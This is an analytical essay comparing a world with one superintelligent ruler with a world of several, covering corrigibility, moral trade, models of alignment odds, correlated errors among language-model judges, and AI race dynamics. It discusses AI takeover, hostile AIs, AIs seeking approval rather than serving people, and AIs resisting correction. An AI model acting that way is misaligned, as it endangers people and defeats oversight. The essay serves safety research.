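Powers are less likely to fight if all of them can become much richer in peace. The engineer Eric Drexler calls such a future Paretotopia, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) considers two parties dividing one unit of resources. If they start with half each, the total grows by 50 percent, and one party takes 90 percent of it, the other party's holdings fall from 0.5 to 0.15.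 But if the total grows a thousandfold and one party still takes 90 percent, the other gets 100, which is 200 times what it had before.

Drexler assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same amount of utility. Trying to take everything therefore becomes a worse gamble as the total grows. Suppose two parties start with half a unit each, and each can either accept half of the new total or try to take all of it, keeping only its original half unit if it fails. If the total grows by 50 percent, trying to take everything is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 37 percent. If the total grows a thousandfold, the chance has to be above 91 percent, because half of the new total already provides most of the possible gain in utility.

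The best outcomes don't require equality. Drexler suggests that billionaires could keep their lead and build starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. He also hopes that new technology will make purely defensive systems possible. Today a country's defences can look like preparations for an attack, so its neighbour arms in response. Defences that clearly couldn't be used to attack would remove that reason for an arms race.

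The argument works best if people direct the AIs. Drexler thinks of AI as a set of services that people and institutions use, and for most people a second million is worth less than the first. A superintelligence that wanted to fill the universe with copies of itself might value the last galaxy as much as the first. In the same example with thousandfold growth, an AI whose utility was proportional to its resources would try to take everything if it had just over a 50 percent chance of succeeding. Growth also can't satisfy everyone who wants to be the richest or to own one particular holy city. In *Paretotopian goal alignment*, Drexler (2024) claims only that the prospect of abundance can reduce the incentives for greed and conflict, which is easier to defend than a claim that it would remove them.

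### When a friendly AI makes a mistake

Wu argues that several AIs would be better than one even if all of them were friendly, because a friendly AI can do terrible things with good intentions. If people asked an AI to make them happy, it might keep everyone on a pleasant drug, like soma in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, because nobody can define happiness exactly and people disagree about what it is. If that AI ruled alone, it would harm everybody, and no other power could correct the mistake. With several AIs, people and AIs could agree on rules in advance. The other AIs could punish or switch off one that broke the rules, and until they did, it could harm only the people within its reach.

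An AI that drugged people against their wishes wouldn't be aligned, so Wu's example compares a flawed ruler with a group in which most of the AIs work properly, not two best cases. An aligned ruler would notice that people disagreed about happiness, ask before doing anything irreversible, and let them correct it. Researchers call an AI that accepts correction corrigible. Forethought defines a corrigible AI as one that lets at least some people interfere with it to prevent it from doing harm.

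That reply is sound, but it depends heavily on the ruler staying corrigible. People already taking soma would be too content to object, and before that a superintelligence might be able to persuade them to accept almost anything. It also matters who can correct the ruler, because if only five people can change its goals, those five hold the ultimate power. A perfectly corrigible AI would obey all their instructions, including some that an AI with good values might need to refuse. MacAskill accepts that there may be a major trade-off between giving an AI good values and making it corrigible.

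He suggests building AIs that reason well about morality rather than AIs with fixed values. An AI that reasons slightly wrongly may find and fix its own errors, but one with slightly mistaken values will probably try to preserve them. He doubts that companies will build such AIs, because they want predictable products that don't say controversial things. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, a world with one dominant AI needs perfect alignment on the first attempt. This is too strict if people can correct the AI later, but then the first attempt must produce an AI that accepts correction.

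Several AIs can catch one another's mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose each of five AIs has a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful plan. If their mistakes are independent and the plan needs a majority, it has less than a 1 percent chance of going ahead. If all five make the same mistakes, for example because they misunderstand happiness in the same way, the chance stays at 10 percent. A single ruling AI could also consult five differently built advisers and follow the majority, but it could stop at any time.

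Stricter checks would also block good plans. If any of the five could veto a plan, and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, only 59 percent of good plans would go ahead.

Correcting a community's mistakes can also conflict with letting it experiment. Suppose a community freely chose to live on soma after hearing all the arguments against it. Neighbouring AIs might disagree about whether they had to correct this choice or respect it. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill worries that a majority might ban the best things in life. He points out that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might consider among the best goods that money can buy. A rule broad enough to prevent Wu's disaster could also forbid many things that some people would have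 wanted.

### Moral trade

A world can come close to its best outcome even if most of its rulers don't have good values. Forethought expects only a narrow range of futures to be near the best possible, and doubts that most people will ever agree on which ones. People who roughly agree today could disagree enormously after long reflection, just as two people who walk from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

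A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a world dictator, with enough time and good advice, would probably discover what was best and do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this because a dictator might not care what was best. They place more hope in trade between people with different values.

In a moral trade, each side gives up what matters less to it for what matters more. If Annie hates littering and Bob cares about recycling, Annie can agree to recycle if Bob stops littering. Environmentalists might keep the Earth wild while utilitarians, who want to spread as much happiness as possible, settle distant galaxies. Sometimes both sides can use the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society that is both blissful and wise. Superintelligent negotiators could find many more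 such deals, and AI might make the contracts impossible to break.

An invented example shows what trade might add. Suppose a single ruler has a 10 percent chance of having good values, which would give a score of 100, and would otherwise create nothing worthwhile and score 0. Its expected score is 10. Now suppose ten equal powers share the world and exactly one has good values. If value is proportional to resources, that world also scores 10, but with certainty. *The Polarity Problem* instead used 10 percent as each AI's chance of being aligned.

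Suppose 1 percent of all resources are near the Earth and the rest are far away, and each power starts with a tenth of both. Three of the powers care only about what is nearby. The good power trades its nearby resources for their distant ones. It ends up with 40 percent of the distant resources, and the world's score rises to about 40.

However, the other six powers may also want the distant resources. If all seven buyers get an equal share of what the three are selling, the score rises only to about 14. Forethought expects this problem to be common, because once people are rich enough to satisfy their ordinary wants, their remaining wants may be ones that are never satisfied, such as collecting galaxies.

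Threats would lower the score. Suppose hostile powers spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out threats against the good power, and each unit they spend does five times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good. The world then loses 5 points, and its score falls from 14 to 9. Even if hostile powers never carried out their threats, the good power might give up much of its share to prevent them from doing so.

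| Assumption | Single ruler | Ten powers |
|---|---|---|
| Value proportional to resources, no trade | 10 | 10 |
| Trade, with no other buyers | 10 | 40 |
| Trade, with six other buyers | 10 | 14 |
| Six other buyers, and some threats carried out | 10 | 9 |
| A tenth of the resources is enough for a score of 80, no trade or threats | 10 | 80 |

The last row has by far the biggest gap, and for human welfare it may be the most realistic. A tenth of the resources within reach of a superintelligence could give everyone a wonderful life, and the other nine tenths might add little. But the good power would have to be able to defend its share. The score in this row also depends on one of the ten powers being good. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of being good, there would be a 35 percent chance that none was, and the expected score would fall to a little over 50.

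*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that moral trade matters only if some people have the right moral views, others don't, and the first group has significant power, which it calls a very specific and perhaps unlikely combination. It is unlikely under a single ruler, since anyone who disagrees with the ruler has nothing to trade. If many groups share power, some will quite probably have better values than others, but it will be harder for those groups to keep enough power to bargain.

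### Paying for what everyone values

Parties with different aims can also pool their resources for something they all value a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. They all value flourishing civilisations, but each values a galaxy spent on a private project, such as making simulated copies of themselves, a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, each spends their whole galaxy on the private project. If they all switch, each gives up one galaxy of private projects and gets a million galaxies of flourishing civilisations, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

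The benefit of cooperation depends heavily on the number of parties. If *N* equal parties cooperate, each gains whenever it values the shared good more than 1/*N* as much as its private project. With a million people, each needs to care only slightly about the shared good, but with ten superintelligences, each would have to value human flourishing more than a tenth as much as its own projects. So a world of ten powers would miss most of the benefit that Forethought has in mind.

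A world with millions of parties would have trouble collecting the money, because each party would do best if everyone else paid. An AI might even change its values to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody could expect it to join a voluntary deal. Forethought hasn't found a voluntary scheme that reliably solves this. It favors a world where power is spread widely among people but a government can still tax them. A single government of this kind for the whole world would be a singleton.

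A single ruler could sometimes do even better. If its own wants were limited, it could satisfy them with a small share of its resources and spend the rest on what everyone valued, while a million people would each have to satisfy their own wants first. But if it never tired of its private project, it would spend nothing on the shared good. And if people always spent a fixed share of their income on shared goods, whatever the price, as they mostly seem to do today, neither cooperation nor the number of parties would change the total spent on them.

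Forethought also gives a stranger reason why a single ruler might spend resources on shared goods. If the universe contains very many other decision-makers who reason as the ruler does, its choice is evidence about theirs. When it spends on something they all value, it can expect them to do the same, and it benefits from everything they create. This reason applies only to a ruler who accepts a disputed theory of rational choice.

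### What decides between the two best cases

If every AI were perfectly aligned and certain to remain so, one would be slightly better than several. It would not have to spend resources on weapons and bargaining, and it would make no mistakes for rivals to correct. The size of the advantage depends on how value rises with resources. In the example of ten powers that each spend a fifth of their resources on defence, this spending lowers the score by 20 points if value is proportional to resources. If a tenth of the resources is enough for a score of 80, it lowers the score very little.

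Wu's argument depends on AIs meaning well but sometimes getting things wrong. With such AIs, a single AI ruler is the better choice if people can still correct it after it has gained decisive power and if several AIs would probably share the same blind spots. If people can't be sure of correcting a ruler, several AIs are better, provided that their mistakes differ and they can make agreements that prevent war and extortion.

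Agreements that strong would make the several AIs almost a singleton. Similarly, a single ruler that protected different societies and accepted correction from them would offer most of what people might want from several AIs. Wu therefore has a stronger argument for calling the two best cases nearly identical than for ranking several AIs above one.

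## The intermediate outcomes

In the middle row of the grid, people get only some of what they need. Wu prefers a mixed group of AIs to a single ruler that only partly serves people, because in a group people can side with some of the AIs against others, whereas under a single ruler they can only wait to see how it treats them. Whether Wu is right depends partly on how much people could contribute to an alliance with an AI, and even more on how many friendly AIs the group is likely to contain.

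### A ruler with several goals

Alignment comes in degrees. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* gives the example of honesty, which an AI can have more or less of. It adds that luck may play a large part, so a developer that works hard on alignment could still end up with a badly aligned system.

If a ruling AI gives people 20 percent of the weight among its goals, they could get much more or much less than 20 percent of a good future, because the result also depends on how quickly the AI's goals are satisfied as it devotes resources to them.

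Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between people and a project of its own. It scores each goal from 0 to 100 and gives people a weight of 20 percent and the project 80 percent. If each unit adds one point to the goal it is spent on, the AI does best by spending everything on the project, and people get nothing. If the value of each goal instead rises with the logarithm of what the AI spends on it, people get 20 units. If one unit is enough to meet all of people's needs, the AI gains 20 weighted points by spending it on them and loses 0.8 on the project, so it meets their needs in full.

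That last version may be the most realistic for material needs. A ruler that could build throughout the solar system could leave people the whole Earth and give up very little, since so little of the sun's energy reaches the planet. Early on, though, all its mines and factories would be on Earth, and sparing the planet would slow it down a great deal. A ruler in a hurry might ruin the Earth before it had anywhere else to build. A small concern for people therefore protects them only if the AI is patient or the concern is strong enough to outweigh the delay.

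An AI could also weight the parts of welfare differently. If it cared about health and safety but gave no weight to freedom, it would give up any amount of freedom for the smallest gain in safety. It might ban mountain climbing, then driving, then leaving home during flu season. The world would score very well on health and safety, but if total welfare is the product of its parts, the lack of freedom would make the total very low.

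Wu is only partly right that people are passive under such a ruler. If the ruler cares what people want, they can change its behaviour by telling it what they want. For example, they might persuade it that they would rather accept some danger than stay indoors. But they couldn't make it care more than it does, and they would have nobody else to turn to if it stopped listening.

### People as allies

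In Wu's multipolar case, people ally with the AIs that support them, fight the ones that want to get rid of humanity, and try to convert the rest. These allies don't have to be aligned, as long as they side with people. Wu compares this to the films *Transformers* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, but in a film the screenwriter can make sure the human characters matter.

With real superintelligences, people might matter very little. Suppose two AIs, each with a strength of 50, fight over resources worth 100, and people have a strength of 1. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, people can raise an AI's chance from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent. Their help is worth about half a unit of resources to that AI, or about one unit if they would otherwise help the other side. If the stronger side always wins, people decide the result when the AIs are less than one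 unit apart, and otherwise their help doesn't change who wins.

Half a unit could still be a good reward for people's help if the AIs were fighting over the solar system. But an AI that wanted their help only to win would have no reason to reward them once it had won. People could rely on a reward only from an AI that cared about them, and that AI would probably protect them whether or not they helped.

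People would have the most to offer early on, while the AIs still lacked the robots to replace them, and people could ask for protections before helping. Later, people would have almost nothing the AIs lacked except knowledge of what people want, which would be very useful to an aligned AI but of little use to the others.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs legal rights, so that both AIs and people gain more from trading than from fighting. One reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. That could happen if people had nothing left to sell, but the AIs might still respect what people already owned. Each AI would want the others to respect its own property, and might worry that if the others could rob people, they could rob it too. Societies don't usually confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, perhaps partly because everyone else would worry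 about losing their own savings.

This is an advantage of having several AIs, since a single ruler does not need property rights. However, the AIs could instead agree on a rule that protects every AI and no humans. That rule is just as simple, and an AI confident of counting as an AI would have nothing to fear from it.

The need to protect people could even weaken an aligned AI. An aligned AI with half of the world's resources might expect to keep half, because it could copy any strategy that worked for its rivals. AI safety researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption. But an AI that needs to keep people alive can't copy a rival that poisons the air or spreads a disease, because these attacks would harm the people it protects and not the rival. It would also have to use some of its resources to support those people.

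Wu also writes as if humanity would choose a side together. People in different countries might support different AIs, as they support different governments now, and a hostile AI could buy some supporters and deceive others. If a tenth of the population worked for the hostile AI, people's small contribution to the other side would be even smaller.

None of this affects Wu's preference for having a choice for its own sake, but someone who cares mainly about results should put much less weight on what people could do and much more on how many of the AIs would look after them.

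### One good AI or one bad one

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of an aligned ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, by the law of large numbers. They think people can survive in that world if a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned. Which world is safer depends on how large that critical mass has to be, which they don't say.

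If each of ten AIs independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, and the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65 percent. The chance that at least three are aligned is about 7 percent, which is lower than the 10 percent chance that a single AI would be aligned.

| Critical mass | One AI | Ten AIs | A hundred AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
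| At least one aligned AI | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| At least one in twenty | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least three in ten | 10% | 7% | Almost 0 |

The law of large numbers helps people only if the critical mass is less than a tenth of the AIs. If it is more than a tenth, having many AIs makes failure almost certain, and people would be better off taking a chance on one.

A lone aligned AI might also fail to protect anyone. Suppose people have some chance of surviving if at least one of the ten AIs is aligned, and none otherwise. Ten AIs are then safer than one if that chance is above about 15 percent, because 15 percent of the 65 percent chance that at least one is aligned is about 10 percent, the chance of surviving with a single AI. That threshold is fairly easy to meet if the aligned AI is as strong as the others, but harder if developers who take care over alignment finish later, so that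 the aligned AIs start out behind.

Suppose that alignment is much easier, and each AI is 90 percent likely to be safe, but one unsafe AI is enough to cause a catastrophe. People then have a 90 percent chance of safety with one AI, but only about a 35 percent chance with ten independent AIs, because all ten must be safe.

The ranking changed because of a different assumption about what a single AI can do, not because alignment became easier. Ten AIs are safer than one if one good AI is enough to protect people, but less safe if one bad AI is enough to destroy them. Both results hold whether each AI has a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of being good.

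The same thing happens if alignment is a matter of degree. Suppose each AI's alignment is a random number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A single ruler's alignment averages 50. Among ten independent AIs, the best averages about 91 and the worst about 9, while the average of all ten is usually between 40 and 60. So ten AIs are much better than one if the best of them determines how people live, and much worse if the worst of them does. If every AI has an equal say, ten are no better on average, but a very good or very bad outcome is much less likely.

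One friendly AI could feed and house everyone even if nine others refused to help. That may not be enough if any of the nine is hostile, because it could release a disease that killed everyone unless another AI stopped it in time. It therefore matters how many of the misaligned AIs are hostile and how many simply don't care.

Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, a 10 percent chance of being hostile and an 80 percent chance of being indifferent, and that people are safe if there is at least one aligned AI and no hostile one. With ten independent AIs, the chance that people are safe is 0.9¹⁰ − 0.8¹⁰, or about 24 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single AI. If each AI's chance of being hostile is 30 percent and its chance of being aligned is still 10 percent, the chance that people are safe with ten AIs falls to about 2 percent. Ten AIs are as safe as one when each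 AI's chance of being hostile is about 18 percent. The starting probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that indifferent AIs do no harm when an aligned AI is protecting people. Without that protection, an indifferent AI could kill everyone by using up what they need.

### When the AIs share a fate

Ten AIs may not be ten separate chances. If every developer uses the same methods and those methods fail, all the AIs could be misaligned together. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that all ten share one fate, which is good 10 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance that they are independent. The chance that at least one is aligned is then

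0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.21.

If one unsafe AI can ruin everything, it helps when the AIs tend to succeed or fail together, because they are then less likely to include an unsafe exception. The chance that all ten are safe rises from 35 percent to about 79 percent, so the chance that at least one is unsafe falls from 65 percent to about 21 percent.

In both cases, the figure for ten AIs has moved towards the figure for one. A higher chance that all ten are aligned or all ten are misaligned always has this effect, because ten such AIs carry the same risk as one. It makes the choice between the two worlds less important, but it can't change which is safer. This assumes that ten AIs with the same alignment would treat people as a single AI would. Ten misaligned AIs might well do so, by dividing up the world between them, but ten aligned AIs could still quarrel.

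### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

The 80 percent above is only an illustration, because nobody knows how likely superintelligences would be to share a fate. But researchers have measured whether today's language models fail together. Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. For example, two models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly, and whose errors are independent, will both be right about 81 percent of the time.

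*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had guessed at random. On another test, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

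If better models make more similar mistakes, superintelligences could be more alike than today's models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group, and adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained only a little of this trend. But they used only multiple-choice questions, and a model can go wrong in many more ways when it writes its own answer or acts in the world.

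Newer models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with trusted answers. Each model was right more than 90 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

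Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation *r* among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, using the formula

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives about 1.4 independent judges. Ten AIs as similar as these three would count as about 1.7, and no number of them would count as more than 1.8. Adding similar AIs therefore provides little more independent evidence, though the formula doesn't give the chance that they would all be misaligned.

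More varied models make more independent errors. The researchers made ten judges from five smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, and these counted as about 3.5 independent judges. The small models' errors were also almost uncorrelated with those of the frontier models (about 0.07). But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. If the AIs that make different errors are also much weaker, they may not survive as separate powers.

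Correlations between pairs can also hide the most important danger here, which is every AI failing at once. Suppose each of three AIs is wrong half the time, and each pair is uncorrelated. In one such group, either exactly two are wrong or none is, with all four combinations equally likely, so the three never all fail together. In another, either exactly one is wrong or all three are, again with four equally likely combinations, so all three fail together a quarter of the time. Someone who looked only at the pairs couldn't tell these groups apart.

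Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in practice. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. Estimates based on the correlations between pairs had predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 percent. With so few problems, the true rate could be from about 3 to 8 percent, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. Even so, the 67 models gave much less protection against a shared failure than the correlations between pairs suggested.

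*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The models tested were older, and the measure makes them look more alike than they are. Spiro counts a forecast's error as the probability the model gave minus the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who said 50 percent every time would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reached that number for unrelated reasons.

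Some models do fail differently. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. So which developers build the AIs may matter more than how many developers there are.

Mixing models also helps in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In other research it cites, combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. The paper argues that models from different companies aren't necessarily independent, because companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same underlying models, and use the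 same tests. And if the instructions for a program are wrong, any number of models can check that it follows them without noticing the problem.

### Do they want the same things?

Two AIs that make the same mistakes in algebra could still have very different goals. Researchers have less evidence about whether AIs share values than about whether they share errors, and the evidence on values is mixed.

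The clearest evidence of different values comes from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), which compares the values models express in the same situations. The values Grok 4 prioritized had little relationship to those Claude 3.5 Sonnet prioritized, while models from the same developer were more alike. The developer mattered much less in *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025). Two models from the same developer gave the same answer about 77 percent of the time, and two from different developers about 72 percent, a difference of less than five percentage points. Some of that agreement would occur by chance.

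More capable models may also have more similar values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values of the most capable models were tightly clustered, while those of smaller models were more scattered. It attributes the scatter to weaker abilities and less thorough training, not to a real diversity of values. It also found that values changed between releases of the same model family. Two companies' AIs could therefore have similar values in one generation and very different values in the next, and measurements made today might be of little use in predicting the values of the AIs that end up with power.

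Models can give very similar answers even when there is no right one. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories questions with many equally good one-word answers. On one question, 95 percent of answers were "oak". When models avoided ketchup, the most popular condiment, 91 percent of their answers were "mustard". The models whose answers conformed most were heavily trained assistants from the major laboratories.

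Other evidence for this sameness is weaker than it first looked. Earlier research had described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because their answers to the same prompt were much more alike than their answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same question will naturally resemble one another. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, but they also got more varied answers just by changing the prompt. The one-word answers avoid the problem because researchers only have to check whether two words match. Even so, giving the same one-word answer, such as "oak", is weak evidence that models share goals.

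Even clear evidence that AIs had different values wouldn't show that their alignment was independent. Ten AIs could want different things and all be misaligned for the same reason. For example, if every developer rewards its AI for answers that people approve of, every AI might learn to seek approval instead of serving people, even if the AIs disagreed about honesty, kindness and every other value researchers measured. A training method that worked could also spread to every developer, because developers copy one another's successes, and the ten AIs might then all be aligned and still disagree about a great deal.

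## How likely each outcome is in each world

The comparison so far assumes that each AI has a fixed chance of being aligned, regardless of who built it or how rushed they were. In practice, that chance probably depends on the conditions under which it was built. One superintelligence could gain decisive power because its developers won a race, or because governments agreed to build it together and took their time. Both routes lead to a unipolar world, but only the race gives developers a reason to skip safety tests.

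Any single figure for how often unipolar worlds end well is therefore an average over the routes to them. Suppose, for illustration, that a race to build one superintelligence ends well 20 percent of the time and an agreement to build one ends well 60 percent of the time. If three quarters of unipolar worlds come from races and the rest from agreements, 30 percent of them end well. If only a quarter come from races, 50 percent end well, even though rule by a single AI is the same in both cases. Several superintelligences can also arise by different routes, such as a race that nobody wins or a decision to share the technology.

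### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a number *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus its safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

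The number *µ* measures how much a team's ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is large, a weak team can't catch up by dropping its precautions. If *µ* is close to zero, the least careful team wins, so every team ends up taking no precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

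Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and neither knows its own ability or the other's. Both choose the same level of safety, *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s*, so the team gains *s* × *d*. But its AI is also more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses *d*/2. Each team therefore benefits from lowering its safety as long as *s* is above one half. Both end up at one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time and there would have been no disasters.

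With *n* teams that don't know anyone's ability, the chance of disaster is

1 − *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or zero if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are therefore exactly as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1.

Information makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams knows only its own ability, it chooses a level of safety equal to half that ability. The winner's ability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third. If both teams know both abilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, because otherwise the other team could cut corners and overtake it. The gap between them averages one third, so the leader's safety does too. Applying the formulas in the paper to other cases with *µ* = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

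| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust one another, which weakens this apparent argument for it. If two teams shared everything they knew and this halved their enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk would fall from 50 to 42 percent. Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk, either. When ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, the weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

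The model always ends with one winner, so it mainly applies to the race to a unipolar world. But a team that expects to survive as one of several powers has less to lose by coming second, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Policies that encourage more AI projects could therefore add teams to the race while giving each team less reason to take risks. When nobody knows anyone's ability, going from two teams to five leaves the risk unchanged if enmity falls from 1 to 0.4, and increases it if enmity falls by less.

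Nobody knows the values of *µ* and *e*, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down, but customers may avoid an unreliable AI, and teams can copy one another's safety methods. Later models often reach similar conclusions. Paolo Bova lists several in a comment on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, which Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward ran in 2026. He thinks most of them suggest that racing destroys most of the future's value, at least in the worst cases, even when the racers bear much of the risk themselves. These models share many assumptions, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

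### Can anyone win?

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The usual argument for racing is that the first state to build a superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument and try to show that anyone who believes it should oppose racing.

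If the premise is true, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished, as in deterrence by sabotage. A state could race without much risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how close the project was, or expected to win themselves. If they didn't understand, there would be no race. Hiding the project would be very hard, since it would need huge datacentres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. If the rivals expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Good security might not help much either, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the project's work may decide to attack.

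Even without a war, the state could lose control of its AI. If AI improved gradually, other states would see the danger coming and either keep pace or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress. Very fast progress also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and losing control of an AI that could defeat every army in the world would be worse than losing control of a weaker one.

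If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a democracy that won the race could stop being one.

The state has to avoid all three dangers. If it had an 80 percent chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all three would be only about 51 percent.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, so inspections wouldn't have to be close to perfect.

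This result depends on the low value of racing alone. If that value were 11 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that was confident of controlling its AI, and trusted itself with the power, might well believe it faced one.

In another of the paper's examples, the United States needs much more assurance before it will hold back. It thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares above all about its own survival will therefore build. To dissuade it, inspections would have to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent, so the United States would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China was holding back. The threshold is higher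 here because the example counts only the risk of losing control, and makes racing look fairly safe.

Inspections are easiest when a military technology looks different from its civilian versions and the economy doesn't depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project could meet both, because it would need the largest datacentres and nobody would yet be using the result. Their argument is weaker if companies reach superintelligence by steadily improving products they already sell, because inspectors would then have to examine datacentres that much of the economy relied on. Katzke and Futerman accept that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would also make inspection harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run, better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.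 An agreement might therefore delay the race by years without ending it.

### Three risks, and a doubt about the race

Rendall and colleagues also describe three risks of a race, but the first on their list is losing it. At most one side can win, and it might not be the side that started the race. The other two risks are war and losing control of AI. They consider loss of control potentially the worst of the three because everyone could lose.

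They expect a race to make losing control more likely. Developers would have less time to work on alignment and would move people and money out of safety research. The United States and China would find it harder to cooperate on that research, and secrecy would limit public debate. Even careful developers would disagree about what was safe, so the least cautious might decide for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns. If each project had just a 1 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous AI to be safe, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would make this mistake would be just over half. But most of those projects will never be able to build a superintelligence, so there are far fewer chances for such a mistake.

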